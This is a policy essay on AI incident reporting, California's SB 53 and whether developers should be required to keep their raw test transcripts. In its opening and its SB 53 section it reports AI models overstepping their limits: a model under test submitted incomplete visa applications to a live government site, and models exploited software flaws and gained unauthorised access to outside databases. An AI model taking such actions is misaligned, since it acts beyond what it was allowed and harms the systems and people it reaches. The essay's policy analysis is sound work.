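Federal officials have since concentrated on incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, at least once because a practice form had failed to load. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put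 a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Because raising a threshold is not an incident, a developer could follow all of this without telling anyone it had done so.

California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would change the example more. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. A developer could not raise a limit the state had set, and an independent tester would probably hold some of the transcripts. But these are proposals, and the headline measures do not include a retention period for test evidence.

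### SB 53 after a year

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) assess California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" that has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. They also find that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note that in the year since the law passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

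They see SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that government can verify and future legislators can use.

This is a good argument for disclosure and seems an even better one for keeping the raw results. A legislator in 2029 who wants to know whether thresholds drifted upwards will have the published frameworks, justifications and summaries, but perhaps not the results behind them. The Act's text also gives officials fewer ways to verify than "trust but verify" implies, which supports the criticism from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

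It is early to judge results. Singer and colleagues list basic questions among the choices California still faces, such as which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until 2027. The Carnegie report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they do not discredit the findings.

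### The case against heavier duties

Governor Newsom made one of the main arguments against stricter law when he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes his message that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A statute that fixed the tests or limits of 2024 would have aged badly, as Anthropic's own thresholds did. That is a reason not to write test scores into law, but a duty to keep whatever tests a developer chose to run would not go out of date in the same way.

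Another objection is that heavy duties favour rich companies. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter commentary on the September 2026 proposals for federal rules, argues that the leading laboratories can afford audits and compliance staff more easily than developers of openly released models. This is a fair objection to any rule that covers every developer, but it applies less to the Illinois audits, which only companies with revenue above $500 million must commission, and hardly at all to storing transcripts, which costs very little.

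State legislators also have a legal reason for restraint. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the New York and California laws are possible targets. A state that demanded much more than its neighbours might draw a challenge first and lose the duties its law already imposes. Because the three state laws are so similar, complying with all of them costs less, which makes them easier to defend as minimally burdensome.

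A duty to keep records could reduce testing. If a company must keep every transcript and a court can later demand them, its lawyers may advise it to run fewer tests or to avoid the ones most likely to produce alarming results. SB 53 would not stop this, because it leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. Legislators could reduce the incentive by keeping the files confidential, as California already does with incident reports, and by setting a minimum amount of testing. But confidentiality would not protect a company from a lawsuit, and a minimum would bring back the problem of writing tests into law.
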